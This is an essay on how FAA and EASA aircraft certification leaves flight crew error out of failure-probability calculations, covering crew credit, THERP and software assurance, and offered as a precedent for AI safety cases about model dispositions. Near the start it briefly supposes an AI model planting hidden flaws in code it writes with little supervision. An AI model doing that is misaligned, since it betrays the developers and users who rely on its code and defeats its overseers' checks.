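# Flight Crew Error in Aircraft Certification and Its Value as a Precedent for AI Dispositions

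## How aircraft systems came to have failure probabilities

Type certification is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design, which a manufacturer must obtain before the type may enter service. For an airliner, the manufacturer must show, among other things, that failures in the aircraft's systems (such as flight controls, hydraulics and electrical supply) are rare in proportion to the harm they could do. The worst failures may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The same analysis relies on pilots to notice and handle many of these failures, but regulators do not ask for the probability that a pilot will make a mistake in doing so.

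That practice bears on the more general question of whether a safety argument that depends on an agent's behaviour needs a number for that behaviour. AI developers now face this question because some of their arguments for releasing a model depend on how the model will behave.

Such an argument, set out in full, is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some of its claims may concern a disposition (many writers say "propensity"), meaning what an AI system tends to do when it is able to do otherwise. For example, if a company wants a model to write its software with little supervision, the safety case may claim that the model will not plant hidden flaws in the code, though it has the skill to. That claim depends on the model's disposition, whereas a claim that the model lacks the knowledge to help a novice make a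 nerve agent depends on inability. Assumptions about pilots involve both ability and disposition, since a crew must be able to diagnose a fault in the time available and must also actually do it.

### Binding rules and advisory numbers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same for the European Union. The FAA's standards for airliners and other large aeroplanes are in part 25 of its regulations, and EASA's are in CS-25. A manufacturer with an American certificate may ask EASA to validate it. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that where the two sets of standards differ, the manufacturer must meet both or negotiate an exemption or an equivalent. Manufacturers therefore press hard for identical standards, and the two regulators have spent some thirty years aligning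 theirs.

Section 25.1309 of part 25 is the legally binding general rule for equipment and systems. Its current version, from 2024, requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", hazardous ones "extremely remote" and major ones "remote". These terms are also defined in words rather than numbers. An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of a type. The section does not contain the figure of one in a billion. Its only numerical probability is 1 in 1,000, which concerns failures that go unnoticed.

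The one-in-a-billion figure comes from guidance. An FAA advisory circular (AC) describes an acceptable way to comply with a rule. The current AC on section 25.1309, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has no legal force, and a manufacturer may propose another method. EASA's equivalent is an Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC), which it publishes together with the specifications, as in *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023). An AMC is not mandatory either, but EASA sets conditions for using another method. Under EASA's *AMC 20-189* (2022), on open problem reports in airborne electronics, an applicant who does so must ensure an equivalent level of safety and get the agency's approval.

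### Severity first, then probability

Where pilots fit in the analysis depends on the definitions of three terms. A failure is an event that stops a piece of equipment from working as intended. An error is a wrong act or omission by a person, such as a pilot, a mechanic or an engineer who misjudged a requirement. Errors can cause failures or make their effects worse, but the FAA does not count them as failures. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that failures or errors helped cause, together with its effect on the people in and around the aircraft.

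Analysis starts with a functional hazard assessment. Early in the design, engineers go through the functions of the aircraft and its systems and ask what would follow if each one stopped or misbehaved. They then class each failure condition by severity. This step is a matter of judgement, and it decides how much probability the condition may have:

| Severity | Effect on aircraft and people | Allowed likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
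| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or increase in workload; possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; crew too burdened to be reliable; or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
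| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

A condition with no effect on safety has no probability limit. For other conditions, the probability is an average for the aeroplane type, calculated by dividing the expected number of occurrences over the lives of all aeroplanes of that type by the total hours they will fly. The limits are deliberately approximate because data on component failures are seldom precise. For the two rarest classes, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the stated figure.

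Pilots appear in this table under consequences. A failure condition counts as hazardous if, among other things, it leaves the crew so overworked that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely. So engineers already judge how people will perform under strain when they classify a failure, and they do it without a human error rate.

### Fault trees

A failure rate of one in a billion hours is too low to measure by testing an aircraft. A single aeroplane flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, which are much higher and which engineers can often get from service records.

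The usual tool is a fault tree. The engineer writes the failure condition at the top and works downwards, asking at each level what would have to go wrong to produce the event above. Where any one of several events would be enough, the branches meet at an "or", and the probabilities roughly add, so long as they are small. Where two events have to coincide, the branches meet at an "and", and the probabilities multiply, provided the events are independent:

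P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Take an aircraft that is lost only if its main pump fails in flight while the standby pump is already dead, and suppose the standby can die without anyone noticing. The main pump fails once in a million hours. The standby has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dead when the crew needs it. Together that makes 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the design just meets the guideline. (The figures are the FAA's own illustration; the pumps are not.)

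A combination of two failures can meet the overall probability limit and still not comply. In a second example from the same circular, a flight lasts 2.5 hours. One part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which gives a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the flight. The other fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but its failure is latent, meaning that nothing reveals it when it happens, and it can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours. The probability that this part has failed therefore climbs to 4 × 10⁻³, or 4 in 1,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ for the flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is well within the limit. The combination still fails to comply because the 2024 rule caps the latent part's probability at 1 in 1,000. The FAA was concerned that an aircraft with a latent failure may be flying one further failure away from disaster, a risk that an average over the whole fleet doesn't show.

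The FAA first attached numbers to the terms of section 25.1309 in a 1982 circular, *System Design Analysis*. It reported there that its most frequent difficulty with manufacturers' calculations was the treatment of events that were not independent. Some analysts entered one failure at two places in a fault tree, in effect multiplying its probability by itself. Others treated two systems as separate when they shared an electrical supply, a hydraulic supply or a source of cooling. The FAA referred readers new to fault trees to a handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but in the same appendix it declined to put numbers on human error.

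### No single failure may be catastrophic

No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The designer must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, and the aircraft must survive, even if there is good evidence that the component fails only once in a hundred billion hours. Duplicating a part does not by itself satisfy this rule, because the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, the failure of two pumps that share a power supply may count as one failure.

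The ban on catastrophic single failures is older than the use of numerical failure probabilities. American regulators applied a "single fault" criterion under the Civil Air Regulations, and in 1970 the FAA rewrote the rule so that manufacturers also had to consider multiple faults. For decades afterwards, the ban rested largely on guidance and practice. In 1982 the FAA wrote that it would not "usually" accept a single fault as extremely improbable. The 2024 rule states the ban explicitly.

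When the FAA proposed a new section on how system failures affect the loads on an aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator argued that the section should exclude single failures that an applicant could show to be extremely improbable. Boeing disagreed. The FAA kept single failures in. It said that its long-standing position did not allow them to be considered extremely improbable, and that excluding them would reduce safety.

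There is a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable and experienced person would dismiss as unrealistic, and the FAA forbids using probabilistic methods to decide which failures qualify. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the European body whose requirements preceded EASA's, took a similar position. The JAA's *System Design and Analysis* considers a part that had never failed in extensive service and says of that record that "it can never be enough". This seems right, because a second independent barrier can still help prevent an accident when the estimate for the first is badly wrong, and a single part has no such backup.

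### One in a billion

Certification rules described the probability of failures in words before they used numbers. American rules used "extremely remote" as early as 1945 to mean what "extremely improbable" means today. The numbers came from Britain in the 1960s, from the standard for certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA's history of the subject, the reasoning behind the numbers was as follows.

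British regulators took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. They estimated, roughly, that a tenth of those accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. On that basis they wanted severe accidents from this source to stay below one per ten million hours:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷

For Concorde itself they stopped there. They set no figure for any individual catastrophic condition, because the single-failure principle was supposed to deal with those, and asked only that all of them together stay within 10⁻⁷. This proved awkward to use. Nobody can say whether a design meets a total until someone has analysed every system on the aircraft and added up the results. So in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, which carried the Concorde approach over to other aircraft, the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than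 a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The first two inputs were rough estimates from experience, but the figure of one hundred was chosen for convenience. The JAA used the word "arbitrarily" in its own version of the derivation. This assumption also makes the limit looser than it looks. An aircraft with three hundred catastrophic conditions, each exactly at 10⁻⁹, would have three times the original total even though each condition met the guideline.

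The figure also matches the verbal definition only loosely. A thousand aircraft of one type that each fly 60,000 hours will fly 60 million hours in total. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 6 per cent chance of ever occurring in that fleet, so it is reasonable not to expect it. But a hundred such conditions would produce six catastrophes on average. The total stays acceptable only if most conditions are well below their limit, or if there are fewer of them than the regulators assumed.

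The FAA adopted the British values in 1982. It first used three classes of severity where Britain had four, and added the separate hazardous class to its rule only in 2024. The values have not changed since Concorde. The FAA justifies them by experience, since aircraft designed on the fail-safe principle, using both the numbers and qualitative judgement, have been acceptably safe in service. That is a good reason to keep the whole approach, but it gives little indication of how much the numbers contributed. The International Federation of Airworthiness, which repeats the same derivation, reports that EASA plans to extend the 10⁻⁹ value to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

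### What the numbers leave out

The budget for system failures that the British regulators divided up was a tenth of the accident rate. The other nine tenths covered all other causes, including crews flying a sound aeroplane into the ground. The calculation therefore excluded such accidents from the start. Section 25.1309 and its guidance never contained a figure for the full risk of flying from which regulators could have subtracted pilot error. However, when a system fails and the crew then mishandles the failure, both contribute to the accident, so anyone analysing the system has to assume something about the crew.

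Even for aircraft systems, the FAA limits how the numerical probabilities can be used. They apply to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, a term the agency does not formally define but which evidently means those whose frequency an engineer can estimate and reduce through design. They are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur. Conversely, a manufacturer may sometimes show that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable without a calculation, if the system is simple and conventional and has a good record.

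Regulators do without failure probabilities for some parts of the aircraft as well as for pilots. In 2024 the FAA removed flight control jams from the probability requirements of section 25.1309 because calculating numerical probabilities for them is not practical. The manufacturer must instead assume that a jam happens, at any position the control normally reaches and in almost any phase of flight, and show that the aircraft can still fly and land. For evacuation slides and emergency lighting, the FAA asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations, because the circumstances of an evacuation vary too much to calculate. Software is the example closest to AI, which is itself software. The JAA held that it is not feasible to assess the number or kind of errors that remain in a program after development and testing. Regulators rely instead on development assurance, which controls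 mistakes through the rigour of the development process without estimating how many remain.

Numbers that partly reflect pilots' behaviour do enter the calculations by one route, an FAA list of probabilities that manufacturers may use for conditions outside the systems themselves. Most are for conditions such as strong winds, icing and cargo fires. But the list also includes go-arounds, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away (7 in 10,000 flights), rejected take-offs (1.5 in 10,000), and flight conditions that call for a stall warning. It gives two figures for the last of these, one in a hundred flights from in-service observation and four in a million from a 2017 report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They differ by a factor of 2,500, which is a reason for caution about rates of this sort. The FAA still accepts them because they are frequencies of events across very many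 flights, and using them doesn't require anyone to predict what a particular crew will do when a particular warning sounds.

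## 1982 to 1988: crew error is left out of the calculation

In 1982, the FAA addressed crew error in a three-page appendix to the circular that first assigned a number to "extremely improbable". The FAA wrote that a numerical assessment of human error by pilots or maintenance staff "is not appropriate for the purposes of conducting a design analysis". It gave no reason, but it told manufacturers what to do instead.

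### Prevented or not prevented

For functions that an aircraft cannot do without, such as the primary flight controls, the FAA preferred designs in which a failure required no action from the pilots beyond ordinary flying. If a failure did require further action, the aircraft had to give an unmistakable warning, and the crew had to be able to deal with the failure. FAA test pilots assessed the warning and the response together, judging whether a crew could act in time without exceptional skill or strength. If a properly trained crew could be expected to cope, the FAA considered that the failure condition "has been prevented". If a satisfactory response seemed doubtful, the manufacturer could not count on the crew when calculating the probability of the failure condition.

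In a fault tree, this allows only two values for the probability of crew error. The probability is 1 if the crew's action is doubtful, so the action gets no credit, and 0 if the action is satisfactory, which removes the branch from the tree. Once the test pilots have accepted two actions, both are treated the same, even if crews get one right 99 times in 100 and the other 99,999 times in 100,000.

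The FAA treated maintenance the same way. After checking that a required task was reasonable, the analyst was to set the probability that it would be completed satisfactorily at one. Suppose mechanics test a standby pump every 1,000 hours. The calculation includes that interval, because it limits how long a failed pump can go unnoticed, but leaves out the chance that a mechanic skips the test or leaves the pump switched off afterwards.

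The FAA said it would accept analyses in the format of the *Fault Tree Handbook* (NUREG-0492), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook that the FAA recommended in the same appendix. Nuclear analysts were by then including human errors in their fault trees alongside broken pumps and valves, but the FAA adopted the method without including human errors.

### A new reason, and conditions for credit

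When the FAA replaced the circular in June 1988, it gave a different reason for leaving out crew error, writing that quantitative assessments of the probabilities of crew errors "are not considered feasible". Better data could answer that objection, but would not help if the calculation were inappropriate in principle. The FAA did not explain the change and may have meant little by it, but it has kept the later position, including in its 2024 guidance.

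The FAA then reasoned that, because nobody could quantify crew errors, manufacturers could take full credit for reasonable crew tasks. The premise alone does not support this conclusion, since it could equally justify giving no credit. The FAA relied on a separate requirement in section 25.1309 that designers minimise crew errors that could create additional hazards. If a design met that requirement, the FAA was willing to assume that pilots would act correctly. It drew particular attention to putting guards over some switches and to placing switches so that a pilot in an emergency would be unlikely to operate the wrong one.

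Crew credit is permission to assume in a safety assessment that the crew will take the right action, with no chance of error subtracted. Under the 1988 circular it depended on these conditions:

- A warning, or the behaviour of the aircraft itself, makes the failure obvious and unambiguous while the aeroplane and the crew are still able to respond.
- The crew can overcome or alleviate the failure condition in the time available.
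- Responding does not jeopardise the crew's other safety-related tasks.
- The response takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The approved flight manual describes the response, unless it is normal airmanship.

The assessor also had to consider how complex the action was. None of these conditions includes an error rate, although each concerns a factor that affects how likely errors are.

Manufacturers could take credit on similar terms for checks that pilots make to find latent failures, but they could not substitute these checks for a practical and reliable warning system. The checks were also of no value against a catastrophic failure that would occur suddenly and without prior indication. The FAA also listed eleven principles of fail-safe design, including backup systems, failure warnings, crew procedures and tolerance of foreseeable errors, and said that one alone is seldom adequate.

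The JAA's version of the FAA text omits "during the time available" from the sentence on crew credit, though it still specifies a timely warning. It also adds that the number of failure conditions requiring more than an instinctive response may affect how well a crew performs. This matters because a manufacturer takes credit for one failure condition at a time, while the same two pilots have to remember all the responses.

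### The nuclear method

Nuclear engineers had been estimating the probability of such errors since the 1970s. They used human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people fail at defined tasks. The best-known method was the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories developed for nuclear weapons work and later applied to power stations. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) described THERP in a draft two years before the FAA's first circular, and the final edition followed in 1983.

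The analyst starts by using written procedures to break a job into tasks. Procedures seldom describe everything people do, so the analyst also watches and interviews the operators. The analyst then draws a tree that branches at each task into correct and incorrect performance, and assigns each incorrect branch a nominal human error probability, for example 0.003 for misreading an instrument during a routine check. The analyst adjusts this figure for conditions such as stress, skill, the labelling of controls and the quality of the written instructions, and then allows for the chance that somebody notices and corrects the error.

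The result can go straight into the fault tree for the plant. One such tree, in an official 1975 study of reactor safety called WASH-1400, covered a supply of emergency cooling water. It listed an operator's failure to reopen a valve after a monthly flush alongside three mechanical failures, any one of which would also have cut off the flow. Swain and Guttmann treated the human error in the same way as the mechanical failures.

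A maintenance example from the handbook shows how far this is from the FAA's approach. A technician disconnects a backup diesel generator every Monday to test it. He forgets to reconnect it one time in a hundred, and the inspector who follows him misses the mistake one time in ten, so these errors alone make the generator unavailable one week in a thousand. Another check four days later, which misses the problem one time in twenty, would reduce the unavailability to about 6 in 10,000. Under the FAA's convention, human error would contribute zero with or without the extra check. Yet one in a thousand is the most the FAA's 2024 rule allows for the latent part of a dangerous two-failure combination.

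#### When one error makes another more likely

An analyst who multiplies error probabilities together can go badly wrong, for the same reason as one who multiplies the failure rates of two pumps on a single power supply. Suppose that an operator has to open two neighbouring valves, that either is enough for the system to work, and that he forgets a valve of this kind one time in a hundred. If the two omissions were independent, he would forget both one time in 10,000. But if forgetting one always means forgetting its neighbour, the true figure is one in a hundred. The calculation needs a conditional probability:

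P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

THERP offers five levels of dependence for estimating the conditional term: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. If *k* is the probability of the second error on its own, and *a* is the degree of dependence, then

P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

The value of *a* is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. As *a* increases, the formula's result rises from *k*, where the first error makes no difference, to 1, which is certainty.

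These fractions are not measurements. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no documented technical basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that much of their method was judgement. They gave general guidance, but no set rules, for choosing among the three middle levels, and they wrote that they made "no apology" for relying on their expertise where data were missing. They had most confidence in estimates for routine operations and called applications to unusual ones "highly speculative". They thought the probabilities adequate for comparing equipment or procedures within a plant, and for gross comparisons between plants. Such comparisons are a much easier test than compliance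 with an absolute limit of one in a billion.

The method was also meant to improve designs. The final edition of Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* describes a second purpose, to help users recognise equipment, procedures and working practices that make errors likely. The FAA wanted something similar from cockpit designers, so the two industries disagreed mainly about whether to estimate the probability of error as well.

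The NRC's staff now use SPAR-H, a shorter method from 2005, and IDHEAS-ECA, which the agency published in 2022. The NRC was still teaching THERP alongside SPAR-H in a 2009 course.

### One failure condition, calculated both ways

Suppose that two failures occur together at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, and that the aircraft then crashes unless at least one pilot responds correctly.

Under the FAA's method, the assessor asks whether the response meets the conditions for crew credit. If it does, the assessor drops the catastrophic branch and treats the failure as one the crew has handled, perhaps with a significant increase in workload. That would make it a major failure condition, for which the guideline is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the design complies. If the response does not qualify, the full 2 × 10⁻⁶ counts as catastrophic. This is 2,000 times the limit, so the manufacturer has to change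 the design.

A nuclear analyst would keep the catastrophic branch and estimate its probability. Say that each pilot, considered alone, has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing to respond correctly. The answer then depends on how likely the second pilot is to fail when the first already has:

| Dependence between the pilots | Second pilot's error probability after the first has erred | Probability that both err | Catastrophes per flight hour | Compared with 10⁻⁹ |
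| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One fifth of the limit |
| Low | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | Slightly over |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | Three times the limit |
| High | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Ten times the limit |
| Complete | 1 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Twenty times the limit |

The design passes comfortably if the pilots err independently and clearly fails if their errors are highly dependent. With moderate dependence, it is at the limit of what the FAA may accept, since the agency can tolerate up to three times the stated figure. Without that tolerance, the design fails once *a* exceeds about 4 per cent, which is below THERP's level for low dependence.

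It is hard to say which row describes a real crew. Swain and Guttmann called complete independence between a worker and the person checking the work "most unusual". They expected dependence to rise when people have similar training and status, and when their tasks are close together in space and time. Two pilots sit side by side, have similar training and look at the same instruments, so a misleading indication may well mislead both. But airlines assign one pilot to monitor the other and catch mistakes. Swain and Guttmann advised choosing the higher level of dependence when in doubt. An analyst who followed that advice would probably reject this design, but another could defend low dependence without breaking any of the method's rules.

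Experiments have not yet settled such choices. Yang and Park tried to measure dependence using student operators on a simplified nuclear simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated values of *a* from about 20 to 100 per cent. Each estimate came from only 12 to 16 trials, in which both actions failed once or twice. The actions were successive steps in one procedure, so the results do not directly concern two people checking each other. Yang and Park used students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simulator. Good pilots would present the same difficulty, because an experimenter can observe how the second pilot behaves after an error only when the first pilot makes one. If the first pilot made one error in a hundred trials, it would take about 10,000 trials to observe a hundred errors.

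The figure of 0.01 for each pilot is also uncertain. WASH-1400 commonly set the bounds on a human error probability a factor of three or ten above and below the central estimate. With moderate dependence and a factor of three, the result for this design ranges from just under 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁸, so this uncertainty alone could determine whether the design passes.

An assessor who grants crew credit leaves crew error out of the calculation but still assumes something about how often crews fail. For the design to actually meet the limit, the two pilots must fail together no more than once in 2,000 occurrences. The assessor is relying on a failure rate at least that low, but nobody has to write the figure down or defend it. When the judgement is wrong, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX, the error does not appear in the calculated probability.

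The FAA's method has a practical advantage over letting manufacturers choose their own error rate. In this example, a manufacturer that needs a result below 10⁻⁹ could get it by assuming that the pilots err independently, without changing the cockpit. To get crew credit, it has to satisfy an assessor that the warning is clear, the time is sufficient and the action is manageable. This is a good reason to insist on the conditions, but a weaker one for treating the crew as infallible once the design has met them, because an analyst could apply the same conditions and still examine what happens if both pilots fail.

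### Software mistakes leave the calculation too

Aircraft computers raised a similar problem. A fault tree can include the chance that a processor fails or loses power, but a computer that works perfectly may still give a wrong command because a programmer made a mistake or an engineer misjudged a requirement. In 1982 the FAA wrote that neither it nor the industry had identified a valid way to calculate the probability of such errors. By 1988 the FAA, like the JAA, considered such an assessment infeasible. Its reason for leaving out software errors had become much the same as its reason for leaving out pilots' errors.

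The FAA relied on development assurance for software instead of a probability. Under this approach, developers must do more demanding specification, review and testing when the possible consequences of an error are more severe. The FAA accepted DO-178, a set of recommendations from the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, and later the 1985 revision, DO-178A. The categories in DO-178A matched the FAA's classes of severity. Errors in a "critical" function could lead to a catastrophic failure condition, those in an "essential" function to a major one, and those in a "non-essential" function to a minor one. The FAA told engineers to ignore the software's complexity when deciding whether a system was complex enough to need a structured safety analysis, because the software was assessed separately.

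Software that has been through development assurance adds nothing to the calculated probability of a catastrophe, and neither does a crew with credit. But development assurance requires more evidence for software that could cause a worse outcome, while the 1988 circular set the same conditions for crew credit whether the pilots' response prevented a major failure condition or a catastrophic one.

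### Why testing cannot supply the missing rates

The FAA asserted in its circulars that nobody could measure the reliability of software to the required level, but it did not show why. The best-known explanation came from two NASA researchers in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from the fact that a program does not wear out. Its flaws are present from the beginning, but the outside world feeds it an unpredictable series of inputs, and occasionally one of them triggers a flaw. If each input has the same probability *p* of doing so, the probability of at least one failure in *n* inputs is

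1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second will process 360,000 inputs on a ten-hour flight. If its chance of failing during that flight can be no more than one in a billion, then *p*, its chance of failing on a single input, can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The program must run for an average of at least ten billion hours between failures.

A tester running one copy would need an average of 1.14 million years to observe a single failure at that rate. Ten thousand copies running at once would need 114 years, and one observed failure would be poor evidence of the true rate. The FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each hour, not to a ten-hour flight, so it would shorten these times tenfold, but continuous testing of ten thousand copies of an expensive system would still take more than eleven years.

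Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers find and fix. In an earlier experiment, one program had a 98 per cent chance of failing on each input after programmers removed its first bug, and less than a 0.1 per cent chance after they removed its sixth. The trend was regular enough to extrapolate, and it implied that the program would meet the requirement once they had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

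The other idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that one faulty version could not cause a failure. The calculation resembles the one for two pilots. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together during an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be as high as about 10⁻². Programmers working apart can still misunderstand the same requirement or make mistakes on the same difficult case. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

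An experiment of that kind can refute independence for programs that fail fairly often, but it cannot establish independence for very reliable ones. Butler and Finelli considered versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a tester could run them for a century and most likely see no joint failure. The tester might then conclude that the system was a thousand times safer than it was.

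Other specialists agree about the limit, though not all think it rules out quantification. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability one can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not all, and that people who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems, which do not include flight controls. If a program receives one input a day in service and a tester can run ten a second, a little over a year of testing would be enough.

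Testing pilots is less impractical than testing flight control software because individual pilots make errors often enough for researchers to count. In the worked example, the crew as a whole must fail no more than once in 2,000 occurrences. About 6,000 simulator sessions without a joint failure would show this with 95 per cent confidence, if the sessions represented real flights. The experiment would be very large, but it would not take centuries. Making it realistic would be harder. Each crew could take part only once, because afterwards it would know what to expect. Even then, pilots in a simulator are likely to be readier for trouble than pilots several hours into a routine flight. The result would also apply to only one failure condition in one cockpit, so the manufacturer would need to repeat the exercise for every other response on which it relied. "Not feasible" is therefore a fair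 judgement about cost and realism for pilots, whereas for flight control software the length of the test alone rules it out.

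## 1994 to 2013: design rules for avoiding and managing crew error

By the early 1990s, computers could fly an airliner for most of a route, and pilots sometimes misunderstood what the computers were doing. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The plane was descending at about 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times the rate the approach called for. One knob on the A320's autopilot panel set either a rate or an angle of descent, depending on the mode. The window above it showed "33" for 3,300 feet a minute and "3.3" for 3.3 degrees. Investigators could not prove what had happened, but one likely explanation was that the crew meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in the mode for rate of descent.

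On 26 April 1994, 264 people died when a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya. The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which commands a climb. The crew then switched on the autopilot, and he pushed the control column forward to keep descending. In that mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to raise the nose while he was trying to lower it. When the crew gave up the landing, the aircraft pitched up steeply and stalled. No part had failed and the autopilot worked as its designers intended, so a fault tree made up of failed parts would not have included this accident.

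After Nagoya, the FAA formed a Human Factors Team of its own staff, European regulators and outside specialists. The team's 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, described weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of what the aircraft was doing. It recommended that regulators evaluate cockpit designs for features likely to induce errors. A design-related crew error is one that the equipment's layout, information or behaviour makes more likely.

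General rules already required that equipment suit its intended function, that the cockpit not demand unreasonable concentration, and that designers minimise crew errors that could create hazards. But there was little or no guidance on how manufacturers should deal with pilots' limits, as EASA later acknowledged in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. That document also contains the text and guidance of the rule that eventually followed.

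### Seventeen years from report to rule

In 1999 the FAA assigned the problem to a joint working group under its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which industry and other interested parties help draft rules. The group reported in June 2004. EASA published NPA 15/2004, a proposal based on the group's work, and adopted the new rule, CS 25.1302, in 2007. The FAA proposed its own version, section 25.1302, in February 2011 and adopted it in May 2013.

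The FAA's final rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), changed little in practice. In the preamble, the FAA said it expected no additional cost or safety benefit, because manufacturers already met the European standard or intended to. The benefit was that the American and European rules now matched.

Six organisations commented on the American proposal. None opposed it, but two aircraft and equipment makers had doubts about how it would work. Cessna complained that its "highly subjective criteria" would lead officials to disagree. The FAA replied that officials already disagreed because they had no criteria. This is a fair answer to the complaint about inconsistency, but it does not address Cessna's point that the criteria were subjective.

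Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, wrote that "very few applicants have truly complied" with the European rule. It also pointed out that most projects modify an existing aircraft, and that these projects often do not have to meet the latest standards. The FAA confirmed that minor changes to a cockpit would not make the new section apply to that aircraft. A cockpit designed before the rule can therefore stay in production for a long time without being fully assessed under it.

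### What section 25.1302 requires

The section covers equipment that pilots use from their normal seats. The manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks that involve it. The manufacturer must consider each item alone and with the rest of the cockpit, because two displays that are each clear may contradict each other.

Paragraph (a) requires the cockpit to contain the controls and information that pilots need for their tasks. For example, pilots who enter a route into a flight management system, the computer that stores and follows the flight plan, need keys to type it and a display to check it. EASA conceded that this might seem obvious, but a review of its standards had found no such explicit requirement.

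Under paragraph (b), controls and information must be clear, precise enough for the task, and easy to reach and use when pilots need them. Too much precision can be a fault, as can too little. A dial lets a pilot check engine speed at a glance, while digits are better for setting an exact value. A required traffic display would be badly placed if the thrust levers hid it when in their normal position. Pilots must also be able to see the effects of their own actions where safety depends on it. A switch's position shows what the pilot asked for, which is not enough if the pilot needs to know whether a valve has moved. Older rules covered where controls were placed and which way they moved, and were not written with cursors and menus in mind.

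Paragraph (c) addresses the kind of confusion seen at Strasbourg and Nagoya. Equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously in every way that matters to the pilots' tasks. Pilots should be able to tell what the system is doing, what result it is set to achieve and what it will do next, without having to know the computer code. EASA's guidance gives the example of a selector that can set either vertical speed or flight path angle. Pilots should have no doubt about which one they are setting.

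Pilots must also be able to intervene in a way that suits the task, for instance by taking over manually from an autopilot. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to also favour designs that keep pilots actively involved. The FAA declined to require this for all systems because it could add a lot of work, but agreed that a design should let pilots understand the situation and see in time when they need to intervene.

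The guidance on paragraph (c) exempted "automatic systems", which run with little or no human involvement. EASA's examples in 2007 included fly-by-wire controls, which carry the pilot's commands electronically, and yaw dampers, which suppress side-to-side swings. In 2023, EASA narrowed the exemption to automatic systems operating in normal conditions. That correction seems sensible, because a system that pilots can normally ignore may need their immediate attention when it fails.

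#### Managing the errors that remain

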